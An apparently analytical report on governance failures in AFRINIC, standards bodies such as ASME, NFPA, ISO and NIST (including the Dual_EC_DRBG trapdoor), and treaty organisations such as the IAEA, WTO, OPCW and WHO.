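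The draft gives the successor the right to take any "reasonably necessary" steps to complete a transition. That right may be enforceable against AFRINIC if its board agrees to the document, but Cloud Innovation and the Mauritian courts would not be parties to it. If Cloud Innovation got the present board's election declared invalid, it could also dispute the board's consent.

A court might order AFRINIC to keep publishing its register after derecognition, and two organisations would then claim to keep the record for Africa. Most network operators would probably follow the one that ICANN recognised. But the American judges who refused to hand over Iran's domain in 2016 worried about a similar split in the domain name system.

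The draft also accepts the authority of local courts in disputes over the rights of members and address holders. Every registry must give them a fair way to enforce those rights. This could be arbitration, but nobody may give up the right to ask a court for interim measures. Cloud Innovation used that kind of remedy to stop AFRINIC from ending its membership. The provision would leave a registry's opponents with their most effective weapon, but it is still right, because a registry that could keep its members out of court would be free to take their addresses unlawfully.

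The new rules will probably come too late for AFRINIC's winding-up hearing, which CircleID expects in February 2027. Registries would have three years to comply with any obligation that was not already explicit or implicit in ICP-2. Sharing data with an emergency operator is probably a new obligation, so AFRINIC might not have to start until 2030 even if ICANN and the registries adopted the draft in early 2027.

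### Objections to the draft

One objection is that the existing registries would judge one of their own. They might be lenient because the precedent could later apply to them, or harsh if one of them hoped to take over the region and its fees. The drafters respond that registries must declare their interests, and that ICANN makes the final decision and must publish the assessments.

The new rules are only a partial answer. When ICANN considers a new registry, it may leave an existing registry's objection out of the count if the newcomer would materially affect that registry's region or revenue. It cannot do this in a derecognition, where the drafters left the registries more control because the outcome is so serious. That choice is defensible, because if ICANN could exclude one registry, the votes of only two registries would be enough to remove another. But it makes inaction more likely,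 and at AFRINIC the other registries and ICANN had too little power to act.

Governments have no vote in any of these decisions. They may comment as part of the wider community, but the draft neither requires nor forbids consultation by ICANN and the registries on a particular case. The drafters briefed ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee on the second version (ICANN, transcript of *GAC Meeting with the ASO*) and met it again in Mumbai in March 2026 (NRO 2026). The committee has not used its main formal power over the draft, which is to give consensus advice to ICANN's board. Its communiqué of 26 October 2026 contained no such advice, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*.

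There are good reasons to keep governments out of the vote. The draft forbids any government to have undue control over a registry's services, and a committee of states might struggle to remove a registry whose host country objected. But the host government would still matter without a vote, because a successor would need its cooperation, or at least its tolerance, to take over the staff and data.

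Other critics thought the thresholds for member requests were too high. The drafters lowered the threshold for compliance reviews but kept the 25% threshold for derecognition. They argue in NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) that derecognition is a last resort, and that a petition falling short of 25% could still give ICANN or another registry a credible basis for acting. At AFRINIC the threshold would be a little over 500 members. Collecting that many signatures from network operators across a continent would be hard, but the party that claimed powers of attorney from nearly half the membership in June 2025 would have passed the threshold easily. The draft counts each legal entity once but has no rule for verifying that a member really supports a request, a weakness that a lower threshold would make worse.

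Some people wanted each region to set its own thresholds. According to a summary of an APNIC discussion, Akinori Maemura, one of the drafters, replied that a universal figure was hard to set because the registries' memberships differ so much. Another participant warned that a registry with compromised governance could misuse the power to set its own thresholds. That warning seems decisive, since the rules exist for registries whose governance has already failed.

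BTW Media's *ICP-2 revision after AFRINIC* (2026) favors a different model, associated with Lu Heng's Number Resource Society, in which address holders could move to another operator. Lu's company owns BTW Media, but the idea is still worth considering. If members could have moved their records to another registry in 2022, AFRINIC's paralysis would have mattered less to them. But portability would also let a member leave whenever its registry tried to enforce a contract. Cloud Innovation could have taken its addresses elsewhere as soon as AFRINIC questioned its use of them. A right to leave that applied only while a registry had no valid board would be easier to defend.

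### AFRINIC's proposed constitution and CAIGA

AFRINIC is also trying to repair itself by rewriting its constitution. The proposal to make resource members' relationship with the company contractual should be compatible with the registries' draft, which defines a member as anyone entitled to vote for the board, even if they are not a member under company law.

The clause that makes the statutory register conclusive would end up helping Cloud Innovation if a court ordered AFRINIC to enter the company in that register. The amendments also need 75% of the votes, so opponents with just over a quarter could block them. Cloud Innovation might also argue that a new constitution is the kind of restructuring that the 2023 order forbids.

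CircleID's *AFRINIC's Constitution Is Africa's Next Internet Stress Test* supports reform only if it restrains AFRINIC's leadership as well as outsiders trying to capture the registry. That condition is reasonable because limiting Cloud Innovation's rights as a member also limits every other member's, and members may need those rights against a bad board.

The CAIGA plan, from an alliance of African governments called Smart Africa, would give governments a role that the registries' draft does not. Under that draft, a council of governments could probably advise AFRINIC. It could not appoint most of the board, because members must elect the majority, and AFRINIC could not depend on governments to fund its services. Whether governments could have a role between those limits would depend largely on what counts as "undue" influence, which the draft does not define.

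ICANN would have to interpret the word when it audited AFRINIC, so the dispute over its support for CAIGA has some practical importance. If ICANN had backed the plan, it would later be judging an arrangement it had helped create, while African governments could suspect it of bias against the plan if it had opposed it.

Mauritius could pass a law, or agree to a treaty with other African states, that protected AFRINIC's records and bank accounts from seizure. Neither ICANN nor a new constitution can provide that protection. A council of governments without such a law or treaty would add more overseers but leave the Mauritian courts' powers unchanged.

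## Standards bodies captured by their own participants

A few words in a technical standard can decide which company makes a sale, because governments copy many standards into law, and insurers, inspectors and customers often refuse products that do not comply. A standards body has nothing to steal comparable to the address blocks and domain names that AFRINIC and ICANN control, since its product is a document that anyone can buy, but control of a single meeting or letter can still be worth a great deal.

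### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that had over 90,000 members and an annual budget of over $12 million in the early 1980s. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the work on its codes. Its boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode.

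McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs for boilers for decades, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold a probe with a short time delay to keep bubbling water from shutting the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer.

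M&M's vice president John James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurer whose controlling owner, the conglomerate ITT, bought M&M within the year. They used their positions as follows:

1. James, Hardin and other M&M officials met, and the two men helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer.
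2. Another M&M vice president sent the letter under his own name.
3. ASME's committee secretary, a full-time employee, followed the usual routine and passed it to Hardin.
4. Hardin treated his reply as "unofficial", which meant that he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.
5. The secretary signed the reply without checking it, and ASME sent it on its own stationery on 29 April 1971.

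The reply implied that a time delay was unsafe, but if the probe is placed high enough in the boiler, the device can still cut off the fuel in time after a short delay. M&M's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME's committee conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. By then James chaired the subcommittee. ASME investigated in 1974, after the Wall Street Journal reported the story, and cleared its officials without discovering James's role, which he revealed to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products".

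Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M and the insurer settled for a combined $800,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the judge awarded Hydrolevel more than $7 million, well over half of ASME's annual budget. An appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation.

In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five of the six relied on a doctrine called apparent authority, which makes an organisation liable for what its representatives do with the authority it appears to have given them, even if they act only for themselves. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the conduct. The five justices replied that such a rule would encourage a society to know as little as possible about its volunteers.

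The weak point was ASME's rule on unofficial replies, which let one volunteer speak for the whole society. ASME later began to publish all written inquiries about its codes with its answers, so a company in Hydrolevel's position could now read a damaging answer. It corrected a few of the answers after review.

### Packing an annual meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, the most influential electrical code in the United States. In 1980 Indian Head, a manufacturer of plastic conduit (the tubing that carries wires through walls), asked NFPA to approve its product. Almost all conduit was steel at the time. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt it.

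According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against the proposal, spending over $100,000 on their memberships and expenses, or about $435 each. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, supplied 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that sold no electrical products. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal.

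The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164. Only about 2.5% of NFPA's 31,500 members voted, so 230 recruits could reverse the result. Packing the meeting required those recruits to attend, whereas the party that claimed nearly half of AFRINIC's votes in 2025 needed only powers of attorney.

Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not violated them. The steel companies had scientific reason to worry that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes in high-rise buildings, and a jury later found that Allied had acted partly out of a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. But Allied could have made this argument at the meeting without paying for new members. NFPA approved plastic conduit in 1984, at first only for buildings of fewer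 than three storeys, and extended the approval to all buildings in 1987.

The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, which American antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. Allied relied on a rule that lets companies lobby the government even if they want to harm competitors. It argued that influencing the code was a way of lobbying the states, because so many of them adopted it with little or no change. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because NFPA was a private association whose voters had money at stake. Companies could present evidence to the association but could not stack it with voters who shared their interest. Obeying the association's rules was no defence if those rules failed to prevent such stacking.

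In 1980, anyone who had been an NFPA member for 30 days could vote, Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). By 2021 the minimum was 180 days, according to Hoey (2021), *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*. A company must therefore recruit its voters about six months ahead, when it may not yet know what the meeting will vote on.

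The meeting also has less power. NFPA (2024) told members that their votes were recommendations to its Standards Council, which bases its decisions on the entire record. If too few members remain for a quorum, the session ends and the outstanding motions go to the council without a recommendation.

These changes make packing less rewarding but not much harder for a patient company, because attendance is low. In the counted votes that NFPA (2026) published for its June meeting, neither side ever received more than 128 votes, so a block of 230 could have won any of them. A group of changes to the fuel gas code passed by 117 to 116 and then had to go to a further ballot, but three changes to the code for fuel stations and garages did not.

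Organised voting is still normal. The *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026), published by the fire sprinkler trade association NFSA, recommended voting for one motion, which NFSA's own vice president had submitted, and against another. Both positions meant more buildings with sprinklers, and the meeting agreed with both. NFSA campaigned openly on a question of safety, and its positions may well have been right. But more than 90 people from NFSA also sit on NFPA's committees, so the sprinkler industry can press its case both in committee and at the meeting.

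### The vote on Microsoft's document format

International standards bodies usually vote by country, but companies can influence a country's vote. By 2006 some governments wanted to keep their documents only in open-standard formats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had just approved one, OpenDocument, which IBM and other Microsoft competitors supported. Microsoft put its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), through the industry group Ecma, which submitted it to ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, for fast-track approval. National standards bodies had five months to examine about 6,000 pages.

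For approval, at least two-thirds of the countries participating in the responsible committee, JTC 1, had to vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all voting countries could vote against. Abstentions did not count. A country could become a participating member shortly before a ballot, and the number of participating members rose from 30 to 41 in the run-up to the deadline of 2 September 2007. Most of the newcomers voted yes.

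In Sweden's national standards body, any company that joined the working group and paid its fee could vote. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined shortly before the 27 August meeting, and the group approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners in Sweden offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft admitted this, called it a mistake and said it had withdrawn the offer.

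The Swedish Standards Institute cancelled the vote three days later, formally because one company had voted more than once. The late arrivals had broken no rule. It was too late to vote again, so Sweden abstained.

| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | At least two-thirds | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All voting countries against | At most a quarter | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

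OOXML failed both tests in September, the second by one country's vote. National bodies had sent in thousands of comments, and in February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider Ecma's proposed answers. They ran out of time and settled most of the answers on a single ballot paper without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and OOXML passed.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. An appeal could go further only if two-thirds of the members of the ISO and IEC management boards supported it. None of the four appeals got that support, and ISO and the IEC published the standard in November 2008.

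It is hard to say how much the recruitment mattered. It did not win the first ballot, several countries changed sides after Microsoft and Ecma had agreed to real changes in the text, and IBM and other opponents also campaigned hard. The recruitment also had an apparently unintended side effect. The subcommittee for document formats had gained many new members too, and its ballots were valid only if half of the participating members voted. That autumn its secretariat complained that unrelated standards were failing because the new members did not return their ballots.

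In the clearest reform afterwards, ISO and the IEC gave their own subcommittee responsibility for maintaining the text of the standard, so Ecma could no longer change it alone. The Geneva meeting had also separated a stricter version from the features that existed only for compatibility with old files.

### A random-number standard with a possible trapdoor

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the US government's encryption standards, and many companies elsewhere follow them. In June 2006 it approved four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks other people's codes.

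Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. "Multiplying" a point by a number gives another point, and it is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The method repeats two steps:

- It multiplies Q by s and publishes most of the result as random output.
- It multiplies P by s and uses the result as the next secret number.

Somebody who sees the output normally cannot work out the secret number s. But if whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number e for which P = eQ, they can multiply the output point, sQ, by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, the result is the next secret number, which reveals all later output. Each block of output omits 16 bits, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

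The NSA supplied the points P and Q and did not show how it had chosen them. According to emails that NIST later released, a NIST cryptographer asked about Q in 2004. A colleague on the drafting team replied that the NSA had rejected a way of choosing Q that would have removed the doubt, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference. NIST kept the generator in its standard. Users could generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the NSA's.

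NIST acted only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. It advised against using Dual_EC, then removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. Reuters meanwhile reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

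The NSA has never confirmed that it kept the number e, and nobody has proved that it did. But the design was dangerous no matter who held the number. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper found that an intruder had altered the code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that the change replaced the point Q in Juniper's own version of Dual_EC. This probably let the intruder read traffic that the firewalls had encrypted.

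The NSA could influence NIST's standards without extra votes because NIST deferred to its expertise. American law required NIST to consult the NSA, and NIST had too few cryptographers of its own to challenge the NSA's advice. NIST convened a panel of outside experts, which recommended in 2014 that it hire more cryptographers so that it could judge that advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted a formal process for developing its encryption standards, with commitments to openness and public comment.

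### Open meetings, expert committees and lawsuits

Letting more people take part in decisions could help prevent failures like those at ASME and NIST, but it makes failures like those at NFPA and in Sweden worse. Leaving decisions to a committee of experts has the opposite effect. As Justice White pointed out in his dissent in Allied Tube, the people who understand a product are mostly those who make and sell it, and the same is true on today's AI standards committees.

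Many bodies try to prevent capture by balancing the interests on each committee. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that members with a stake in the outcome can take part ethically if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests. This is sound advice, but balance protects only the decisions a committee makes together, and Hardin wrote ASME's reply alone. Disclosure would have added little in the NSA's case, because its interest in reading other people's messages was already known.

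Lawsuits offer a further check on standards bodies, but they can also discourage them from doing useful work. The dissenting justices in Hydrolevel noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about its boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had led to a $7.5 million judgment against it, and they feared that it would stop answering. They also thought it odd that the companies behind the fraud had settled for only about a tenth of that amount.

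NFPA had filed a brief on ASME's side. Its chief executive, James Shannon, repeated the complaint at the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003). He said competitors had named NFPA in several antitrust suits and that, although no court had ever found it liable, the suits were expensive and the threat of triple damages severely restrained bodies like his. Indian Head had at first sued both NFPA and Allied, but then dropped NFPA from the case.

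Congress responded with a compromise, which President Bush signed on 22 June 2004, according to EHS Today's *President Signs Legislation Protecting Standards Development* (2004). Under the version in the Congressional Record (2003), a standards body that tells the antitrust authorities what it is doing pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. The companies that take part still face triple damages, which largely answers the dissenters' complaint, because those companies stand to profit from an abuse.

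The protection covers the interpretation of standards, but only for bodies with open, balanced procedures that allow appeals. This gives societies a reason to adopt such procedures, since one that still let a single volunteer issue "unofficial" interpretations might not qualify.

Most of the evidence that liability makes standards bodies timid comes from the bodies themselves, which had an interest in being exempt from it. After losing its case, ASME kept answering questions and published its answers, which it had not done before it was sued. Smaller bodies may well have been more cautious, but neither the hearing nor the bill's findings named one that had cut back its work.

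Antitrust liability would have done little about Dual_EC. Congress noted that standards written by government bodies generally can't be challenged under antitrust law, and the NSA was not trying to sell anything. Independent cryptographers were the only outside check, and NIST took six years to act on their warning.

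## Treaty organisations: protected from lawsuits, exposed to member states

ASME and AFRINIC are each private organisations under one country's law, so a court could order either to pay damages or stop work. States that create an organisation by treaty usually protect it from such orders with jurisdictional immunity. AFRINIC had no such immunity, and giving registries a treaty basis is an obvious response to its experience.

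### How immunity would have stopped the freeze

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is based in Vienna. A headquarters agreement signed with Austria in 1957 protects it from lawsuits there. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) gives it similar protection in every member state that accepts the agreement.

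Section 3 of the 1959 agreement gives the Agency and its property immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the Agency waives it. Section 4 protects its assets from seizure or interference by courts, governments and legislatures. Both sections apply "wherever located and by whomsoever held", so they cover money in an ordinary bank. Even if the Agency agrees to be sued, a successful claimant cannot seize its property.

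If AFRINIC had had the IAEA's immunity in 2021, the Mauritian judge would have had to refuse Cloud Innovation's request to freeze AFRINIC's accounts, or lift the freeze once AFRINIC or the foreign ministry objected. A judge unaware of the immunity might still have held up payments for a few days, but not for the 84 days they were actually held up.

| Event at AFRINIC | Effect of IAEA-style immunity |
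|---|---|
| The order that the FBI obtained in 2019 | The court could not compel AFRINIC to hand over records |
| Injunctions protecting Cloud Innovation's membership, 2021 | The company would have to use a procedure outside the national courts |
| Freeze on the accounts, 2021 | The banks would go on making payments |
| Injunctions against elections and board meetings, 2022 | AFRINIC could hold both |
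| Receivership, 2023, and winding-up petition, 2025 | The court could not hear either case |

The first row shows a drawback of legal protection, since AFRINIC says that this order alerted it to the theft of its addresses. The IAEA's archives are inviolable, and its officials have immunity for their official acts. The Agency must cooperate with national authorities. It must also waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice, but only if the Agency itself judges that the waiver would not harm its interests. An organisation embarrassed by an insider theft might be slow to decide.

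Immunity also works only where national courts apply it. Each state accepts the 1959 agreement separately, may attach reservations, and must be able to give effect to it under its own law. Britain gave it legal effect through the *International Atomic Energy Agency (Immunities and Privileges) Order, 1961*. A registry with immunity only in Mauritius could still have lost access to an account in London.

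A body can get this protection without a founding treaty. The Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, is a foundation under Swiss law and has had a headquarters agreement with Switzerland since 2004. Such an agreement is much quicker to negotiate than a treaty among dozens of states, but the protection then depends largely on one government.

### The price of immunity is another remedy

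Treaty organisations should have another way to resolve complaints that courts cannot hear. Section 33 of the IAEA's agreement requires the Agency to provide a way of settling disputes over contracts and other private matters. European human rights law gives organisations another reason to provide one.

*Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) concerned two men who had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt on contracts with foreign firms. They asked the German labour courts to recognise them as the Agency's employees under a German law on temporary staff. The courts refused to consider the claim because the Agency had immunity, and the men complained that this denied them a fair hearing.

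The European Court of Human Rights accepted that immunity has the legitimate purpose of protecting organisations from interference by individual governments. But it held that states cannot escape their human rights obligations by handing work to an organisation. One "material factor" was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could have gone to the Agency's independent appeals board or sued the firms that hired them out, so the judges unanimously found no violation.

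The test was not very demanding. The men had not tried the appeals board, and it was uncertain whether the board would count them as staff. In a 2013 case about the Srebrenica massacre, the same court held that the lack of an alternative remedy does not automatically make immunity unlawful, at least for the United Nations. Still, if an organisation based in Vienna, Geneva or The Hague offers its customers no tribunal at all, a national court may decide to hear their claims.

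If AFRINIC had had immunity, an arbitration panel would have been the natural substitute for the courts. A panel might have served Cloud Innovation better in one respect, since the Mauritian courts did not decide in the first two years what the contract allowed. But it would have needed the power to order AFRINIC to leave a member's addresses alone until it had ruled. Otherwise AFRINIC could have deleted the company's entries on a disputable reading of its bylaws, and a later award of money would not have brought back the company's customers. The registries' draft governance document preserves the right to ask a court for interim measures, so its drafters would have to rewrite that clause for a registry with immunity.

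A cholera epidemic in Haiti followed poor sanitation at a camp of UN peacekeepers. Because the UN was immune from lawsuits, the victims could not get compensation through the courts, and they had no good alternative. Immunity also gives an organisation less reason to find its own mistakes.

### Immunity in American courts after *Jam*

The United States gives many international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments under a 1945 law. When Congress passed it, people could hardly ever sue foreign governments in American courts, but they can now do so over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

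The International Finance Corporation (IFC), an arm of the World Bank in Washington, lent $450 million towards a power plant in India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in 2015, alleging that pollution from the plant had ruined their land and water. The IFC's own ombudsman had found that it did not supervise the project properly. According to *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a note on the case in the *American Journal of International Law*, the IFC argued that the 1945 law had fixed its immunity at the level foreign states had that year. The US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one (SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*), holding that an organisation's immunity changes along with that of foreign states.

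The farmers gained less than this suggests. The government had told the justices that it seriously doubted whether the IFC's conduct fell within the commercial exception, and the lower courts later dismissed the case because the core conduct took place in India. A freeze like the one in Mauritius would also still be difficult, because American law lets a creditor attach a foreign state's property before judgment only if the state has expressly waived its immunity from this.

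A registry would be more exposed than a development bank. American courts look at the nature of an activity, not its purpose, and a contract to provide a service for an annual fee looks commercial even if the provider is a non-profit with a public task. But the 1945 law is only a default. The International Monetary Fund, also in Washington, has full immunity under its charter, and the founders of a new organisation could copy that clause. They would have good reason to, since the president can limit or withdraw immunity under the 1945 law, and an organisation relying on that law alone would need to stay on good terms with the White House.

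Justice Breyer, the only dissenter, worried that lawsuits would interfere with the core work of organisations such as the IFC. Others told the Court that some risk of being sued would make organisations take complaints more seriously. Both arguments are plausible. A charter that combines full immunity with a tribunal that can give binding remedies would partly address both.

### The WTO's empty appeals court

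No litigant could have done to the World Trade Organization (WTO) what Cloud Innovation did to AFRINIC, but one WTO member did something similar without going to court.

When one country accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case and issues a report. The WTO adopts the report unless its members reject it by consensus or one of the parties appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear each case. Appointing a member requires consensus, so any country can block an appointment.

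The United States blocked one reappointment to the WTO Appellate Body in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020), a note in the same journal. The last member, Zhao Hong of China, left on 30 November 2020 (Wu, *‘Painful’ exit of Chinese member leaves WTO appeals body without a judge*). The treaty requires member states to fill vacancies "as they arise", but nobody can enforce that duty against a state that objects.

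At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO begin filling the seats on its Appellate Body. The United States rejected the proposal, the 102nd of its kind, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The United States complains that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers. It published a 121-page report in February 2020, and now counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. It objected that the body missed deadlines, treated its own rulings as binding precedent, and let its members finish cases after their terms had ended. Some of this criticism is fair, and the other member states had not acted on it. The United States had lost important cases and had few other ways to force a change. But blocking appointments disabled the body for every country, including those that agreed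 with some of the criticism.

The dispute over expired terms resembles the one about AFRINIC's directors. The Appellate Body's own procedures let departing members finish their cases, and two did so in a dispute over American duties on Canadian paper. The United States argued that the ruling was invalid because none of the three people who made it was a proper member, two because their terms had expired and the third because of alleged ties to the Chinese government. The WTO adopted the ruling anyway, since blocking it would have taken a consensus. Appointments also require a consensus, which is why a single country can block them.

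### Appeals into the void

The loser of a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members. The appeal cannot be heard, so the panel's ruling does not become binding. By early 2022, 21 disputes were in this position.

The United States uses this route as well. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act that rewarded companies for using American components (Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*). On 24 February Washington blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, and it also appealed the ruling to that body (Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

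The European Union has done the same, appealing in November 2025 against a panel's findings on subsidies in a dispute with Indonesia. According to *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU had repeatedly invited Indonesia to agree to arbitration instead. That is a better excuse than Washington's, but it left the case just as unresolved. Once one country has left a court without judges, even the court's defenders have reason to file appeals it cannot hear.

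In April 2020, the EU and 18 other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a clause in the WTO's rules that lets two countries settle a dispute by arbitration, so it needed neither a consensus nor a new treaty. Members choose a pool of ten arbitrators. Three of them hear each appeal and should decide it within 90 days.

Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing its membership to 62, which covers 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026)). The EU and its 27 states make up 28 of the 62. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) also lists Japan, China, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Mexico. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not on the list.

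The arrangement protects less trade than its members' 60.4% share of world trade suggests, because both sides in a dispute must belong to it. If members traded with all countries in proportion to their size, only about 36% of world trade (60.4% of 60.4%) would be between two members. Brazil, for example, asked in November for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. Because the United States is not a member, it could block a ruling in Brazil's favour by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

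The MPIA had produced only two awards by July 2025, when the law firm International Arbitration (2025) wrote about the second. The low number need not mean failure, since a country that cannot avoid a ruling by appealing indefinitely has more reason to settle or accept the panel's decision. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually serve all members. They also argue that many proposals for reforming appeals would weaken the appeals process.

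The workaround was possible because arbitration needs only two willing parties. A single register is harder to replace this way, because if two groups of countries kept separate lists of the same addresses, they would confuse everyone who relied on them.

### The removal of José Bustani

Member states can also remove an organisation's head. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons. In 2000, its members unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a second term lasting until May 2005.

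In early 2002 the United States demanded that Bustani leave, accusing him of poor financial management and ill-judged initiatives. He had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought his inspectors into the country. He said Washington wanted him out because inspections might undermine the case for war. The US government denied this.

The United States had financial leverage because it was responsible for 22% of the OPCW's budget. The organisation was already short of cash because members paid late, and diplomats understood that American dues might stop if Bustani stayed. Many delegates may have cared more about saving the organisation than about who was right.

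The first attempt to remove the director-general, a motion of no confidence in the Executive Council in March, fell short of a two-thirds majority, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then obtained a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed with 87% of the votes cast, although only about a third of the OPCW's 145 members had supported it. The convention had no procedure for dismissing a director-general.

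Bustani could not usefully sue in the Dutch courts because the OPCW had immunity. He went instead to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a decision by its member states. The tribunal rejected this argument and ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that it would offer little protection if the members could end it whenever they liked.

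It awarded him his lost pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for a year. The alternative remedy that immunity requires worked for Bustani as an employee, but it came too late to protect the office. The OPCW paid the award, so the countries that had opposed his dismissal shared the cost with those that had voted for it.

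### The World Health Organization's missing money

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The WHO coordinates responses to epidemics and maintains the international classification of diseases, which hospitals use to code diagnoses. The United States had been its largest donor.

The WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged the 76 departments at its headquarters into 34. It also lost about a quarter of its staff, 2,371 of the 9,401 it had at the start of 2025. These figures come from *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that draws on Reuters and a South Korean newspaper. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied in September that the organisation was in crisis and said he expected no new round of cuts, according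 to *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (РИА Новости, 2026), an article from Russia's state news agency.

The United States also left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. When it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country first paid what it owed for the current year. The WHO has no practical way to collect the money. It can suspend the vote of a member in arrears, but that has no effect on a state that has already left, and states, like the WHO, have immunity from lawsuits.

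The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now pays the most in compulsory dues to the WHO, though its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. In May 2025 it promised an extra $500 million over five years. Lin's article, from an outlet with little sympathy for Beijing, reports no record of any payment 17 months later and notes that China has also put forward a candidate to succeed Tedros. Any large state may nominate a candidate, but the WHO is badly placed to disappoint China after losing its biggest funder.

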